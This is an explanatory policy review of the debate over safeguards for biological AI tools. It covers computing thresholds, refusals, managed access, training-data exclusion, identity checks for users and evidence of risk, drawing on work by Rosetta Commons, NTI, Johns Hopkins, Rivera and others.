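In December 2024, Curtis and colleagues answered the same US government request for advice as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. All four authors are associated with Rosetta Commons, whose director endorsed the response, but it is not the consortium's official position. The response drew on two meetings of protein scientists and a survey of about 50 people. Roughly half the respondents had come across a published article whose safety or security implications worried them, so the community's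 doubts about safeguards don't come from indifference to risk. Respondents disagreed about whether limiting access to protein design tools is sometimes justified.

Rivera makes a similar case in a September 2025 white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. He interviewed people on both sides, including Sarah Carter, who co-wrote NTI's guidance, and Samuel Curtis of Rosetta Commons.

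### Computing thresholds and refusals

Curtis and colleagues consider computing power an especially poor measure of a biological model's risk, because doing well on a worrying task often takes precise knowledge of a narrow subject. Small models can also beat large ones. Rivera mentions one with a handful of simple parameters that ranked tenth of 72 on a standard benchmark of mutation effects, ahead of some large protein language models. A computing threshold would miss a dangerous model of that size.

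Johns Hopkins's other conditions could still cover such a model, and its threshold triggers only an assessment or evaluation. Rivera would prefer thresholds based on what a model can do, and so would Johns Hopkins once suitable tests exist. They disagree mainly about whether to use a crude rule until then.

The objection to refusals is harder to answer. A chatbot can sometimes detect a harmful purpose in the wording of a request, but Curtis and colleagues point out that a user's purpose can't be inferred from an amino acid sequence. Vaccine developers stabilize viral proteins and gene therapy researchers modify viruses to reach particular cells, and either kind of work could look alarming out of context. A structure predictor that withheld some structures would also not be doing what it was built to do.

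*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for checking the users of biological AI tools, accepts much of this argument. It describes keyword filters and output screening as badly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. It keeps output screening as one layer of protection but relies more on verifying users and watching for unusual behaviour. If Curtis and colleagues are right about refusals, the case for controlling access becomes stronger, although they also have doubts about access controls.

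### Restricted access

Rivera concludes that managed access is "not the most appropriate control" for current biological design tools. His main reason, apart from the cost to academic laboratories, is that experts have not agreed on how someone would misuse these tools. Without that agreement, a developer can't tell which tools need checks or whom the checks should keep out.

The harm to science is easier to identify. Restrictions make models harder to check and adapt, and can lead other groups to spend months rebuilding a tool, as happened with AlphaFold 3. Curtis and colleagues cite research that depended on the inner workings of published models, which a hosted server would not have revealed. If academic models do need user checks, Curtis and colleagues want someone else to support that work, and they want other scientists to remain able to develop the models further.

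Rivera expects managed access to hinder legitimate science more than it would improve security, but he does not estimate the size of either effect. He is judging the tools available in 2025 and expects riskier ones in the near to medium term.

Carter and Butchello answer some of these complaints in NTI's framework. They would leave the lowest-risk tools completely open and, whenever possible, have developers accept peer review, reproduction of results and further development as legitimate reasons for access. They also note that some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data without receiving the weights. This would help a laboratory that wants to specialize a model, but not one that wants to study or redesign its internal workings.

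Both sides agree that hosting a model can bring in new users, as Curtis and colleagues say web servers have done. But a developer can both run a server and publish the weights, so wider use alone is not a reason to withhold them.

A better reason is that developers can lift a restriction later but, as Rivera concedes, can't control a model after an open release. When the risk is uncertain, this favours caution.

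On its own, however, the argument would justify restricting every model, and research lost during a delay may also be hard to recover. NTI's risk levels are meant to prevent such broad restrictions, but rating a tool requires some idea of how people might misuse it, and Rivera says that is missing. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), from GovAI, an AI policy research organization, recommends verifying users only for powerful models with potential for misuse. Rivera might accept that for some future models.

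### Data limits

Rivera argues that broad data restrictions could hinder medical research. Data that connect a virus's genes to the severity of the disease it causes could help someone make a worse virus, but scientists also need them to develop vaccines and treatments. Biological data are already scarce compared with the text available for training LLMs, so broad restrictions could hold back useful models.

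Curtis and colleagues mention NTI's proposals on training data but don't argue against them specifically. They want governments to support shared databases run by the scientific community, similar to the Protein Data Bank. Database operators could screen sensitive entries, track how scientists use the data, and anticipate what models trained on it might be able to do.

Rivera, too, accepts some controls. He would restrict sensitive or potentially high-consequence data and leave the rest open, which is close to what Bloomfield and colleagues later proposed. Yassif says it is still unclear whether the restrictions need to cover only data on human pathogens or much more.

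Recent experiments partly explain why. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2 in several sizes, with and without viral proteins. Larger models are generally better at predicting the effects of mutations. Excluding viral proteins did little harm to research on other proteins, where the models still gained 99% of the improvement from increased size, but on viral proteins they gained only 36%.

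When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, the loss of performance was largely limited to those groups. This suggests that narrow restrictions could work without making models worse at everything else. Scientists who study the excluded viruses would still have weaker models, however. The experiments also covered only one family of models, with a single training run for each version.

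The same study supports one of Rivera's criticisms, that data exclusion can't be the main protection for a model with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues found that exclusion was not a robust safeguard by itself. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from tests of Evo 2.

But Rivera thinks exclusion works only when combined with access controls, which he opposes for current tools. His position would leave today's open models heavily dependent on the screening of DNA orders, which he describes as a late checkpoint that nobody should rely on alone.

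The vaccine funder CEPI is a partial counterexample to the claim that controls harm vaccine research. CEPI would suffer from such harm, yet it plans managed access for its own platform and is working with RAND to identify ways people could misuse it. The plan shows that one vaccine organization considers the drawbacks of controls acceptable, but there are no results yet.

### Is there enough evidence of danger?

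Another group, Peppin and colleagues, questioned whether the evidence justified so much concern. The researchers, who come from AI companies, universities and a research institute, posted a preprint in December 2024 and published the final version in June 2025. They reviewed public research on whether LLMs help people plan biological attacks and whether biological tools help them create harmful agents. They found that the studies were immature and often speculative, and concluded that the LLMs and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk.

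The LLM studies at least included experiments. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found that access to an LLM gave a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Both studies were small and tested planning, not laboratory work.

For biological tools, Peppin and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. They cited studies that found structures predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold less useful for computer-based drug discovery than structures determined by experiment. They also noted that biological data were scarce and that making a harmful agent still took skill and equipment. They knew of no case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm.

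They recommended studying the whole process that leads to harm, rather than a model's abilities alone. They also wanted more attention on models built for biology and less on general-purpose models. They asked policymakers to develop better explanations of how AI could increase risk, and better ways to test those explanations, before requiring assessments that might not measure the right thing.

Only part of these scientists' argument conflicts with the guidance. Biosecurity organizations also want biological models examined more closely, and Peppin and colleagues wrote that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible". The lack of good studies weakens the case for burdensome restrictions, particularly on tools that couldn't plausibly lead to harm, though it can't show that a tool is safe.

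#### What researchers have measured since

The review by Peppin and colleagues first appeared before Evo 2 and before the Stanford team produced 16 working phages. The phage experiment is stronger evidence of capability than anything they had for biological tools, but it did not test whether a model would help someone cause harm.

In 2024, Curtis and colleagues doubted that LLMs would make much difference to a knowledgeable or determined attacker. They cited a test in which GPT-4, asked to write instructions for the Rosetta software, mostly repeated existing tutorials, with mistakes. LLM agents can now operate some biological tools themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that testing each separately would miss.

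Aharony (2026) and an unnamed colleague argue in an August post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, that basic measurements are still missing. They point out that a catalogue can record a model's size and safeguards without showing what the model enables people to do. They call for experiments whose results would change policy. For example, restricting pathogen data could reduce risk without affecting most research if models learn about pathogens mainly from those data, but it may achieve little if models can learn the same things from distantly related organisms.

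Maiwald and colleagues published evidence on this question within weeks. Their models did not readily generalize from one group of viruses to another, which supports targeted data controls, at least for models like ESM-2. Excluding viral data also had a larger effect on bigger models.

Aharony writes that the call for research might be wrong because general-purpose AI could make specialized biological models irrelevant, or because laboratory work could remain the real obstacle to misuse. One reader of *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* replied that automated laboratories might soon make that work easier.

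Some findings may also be too dangerous to publish, as Aharony acknowledges. Responsible researchers may therefore withhold the most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous, which would make sceptical scientists harder to persuade because they would have to trust a summary. Many of those surveyed by Curtis and colleagues already doubted the safety reasons developers had given for restricting tools.

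### Who counts as a legitimate scientist?

Identity checks can exclude people who have done nothing wrong, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such checks often favour established institutions. *Know Your Scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff. This is efficient for a large university but difficult for someone without a recognized employer.

Data restrictions could have a similar effect. Rivera warns that wealthy laboratories could generate their own data or obtain privileged access, while others could be left without the data.

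Suppose a biologist at a new institute in a poor country wants to download a level 2 (low-risk) model. She has no institutional email address and few publications. Under NTI's framework, she could still qualify by showing that she belongs to a relevant group or by giving a reasonable explanation of where she works. If the developer also hosted the model, she could use the hosted version without any check. The hosted version might help her more than the weights would, because her institute may not have the computers to run a large model.

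The framework excludes fewer people than a rule based on email addresses would. But a reviewer still has to judge an applicant's explanation, and may more readily trust someone from a familiar university. At the higher risk levels, the applicant would face checks even for hosted access.

Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees controlling access to data can take months to decide, and that scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or intended to block unpopular research. They propose guaranteed response times and a right to appeal government decisions to a neutral arbiter. These measures would give rejected scientists some protection, but they are designed for a government system, and a small laboratory checking its own users could hardly run an appeals process.

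### What the critics propose instead

Curtis and colleagues want evaluations to focus on the few models most likely to help give an organism dangerous traits. Evaluators would consider who might realistically misuse a model and how much it adds to what existing tools can do. Scientists would think about misuse while planning a project and could commit to an evaluation plan in advance. The government would supply standard tools and expert advice, and funders could favour applicants who use them. Researchers would also test safeguards before anyone recommended them widely.

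These scientists give particular priority to DNA screening and suggest grants and competitions to develop screening that can recognize dangerous proteins unlike any in nature. Protein designers have the right skills for this work, and open models could help them do it.

In some ways Rivera would go further than the voluntary guidance. Once experts have defined the dangerous capabilities, the US government should, in his view, require reviews of federally funded projects likely to produce them, before funding and again before release. He suggests that private developers of such models could be required to report to the government and submit their models for testing. He also wants Congress to put an agency or independent body in charge of screening practices, with voluntary stress tests of DNA suppliers.

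Much of this overlaps with what biosecurity organizations want. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, also calls for safeguards proportionate to risk and for an assessment before research begins that considers whether a safer alternative exists. But it recommends access controls and monitoring as well, so that protection continues throughout a model's life.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

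Better measurements could settle some of these disagreements, but others are about which costs and risks people should accept.

| Dispute | What researchers could measure | What would remain a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds | Whether models above the threshold do better on tests of worrying abilities | How many harmless models to assess in order to catch a dangerous one |
| Data exclusion | How much ability it removes, and how much it sets back work on vaccines and treatments | Whether virus researchers should bear that cost for the sake of public safety |
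| Restricted access | How many projects it delays or prevents, and how often hosts detect suspicious use | How much delay to accept for a lower chance of a rare disaster |
| Identity checks | How often developers reject applicants from different countries and kinds of institution | How many legitimate scientists it is acceptable to turn away |

The hardest thing to measure is how much a model raises the chance of a serious attack, because such attacks are rare and nobody can ethically run the full experiment. Researchers can test parts of the process with harmless substitutes, but people will have to make decisions before the evidence is complete.

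Curtis and colleagues want evidence that a safeguard works before scientists have to accept it, while Johns Hopkins wants developers of certain models to assess the risk before release. When the evidence is poor, this difference over who has to prove their case matters even if both sides agree on every fact. The first rule tends to leave models open, and the second tends to delay their release.

Some scientists also value openness for its own sake. They believe that anyone should be able to verify and build on published research, so they might object even to checks on users that were free, quick and fair. Someone who thinks that even a tiny chance of a pandemic outweighs months of delay might still support those checks after learning exactly how much research they had slowed.
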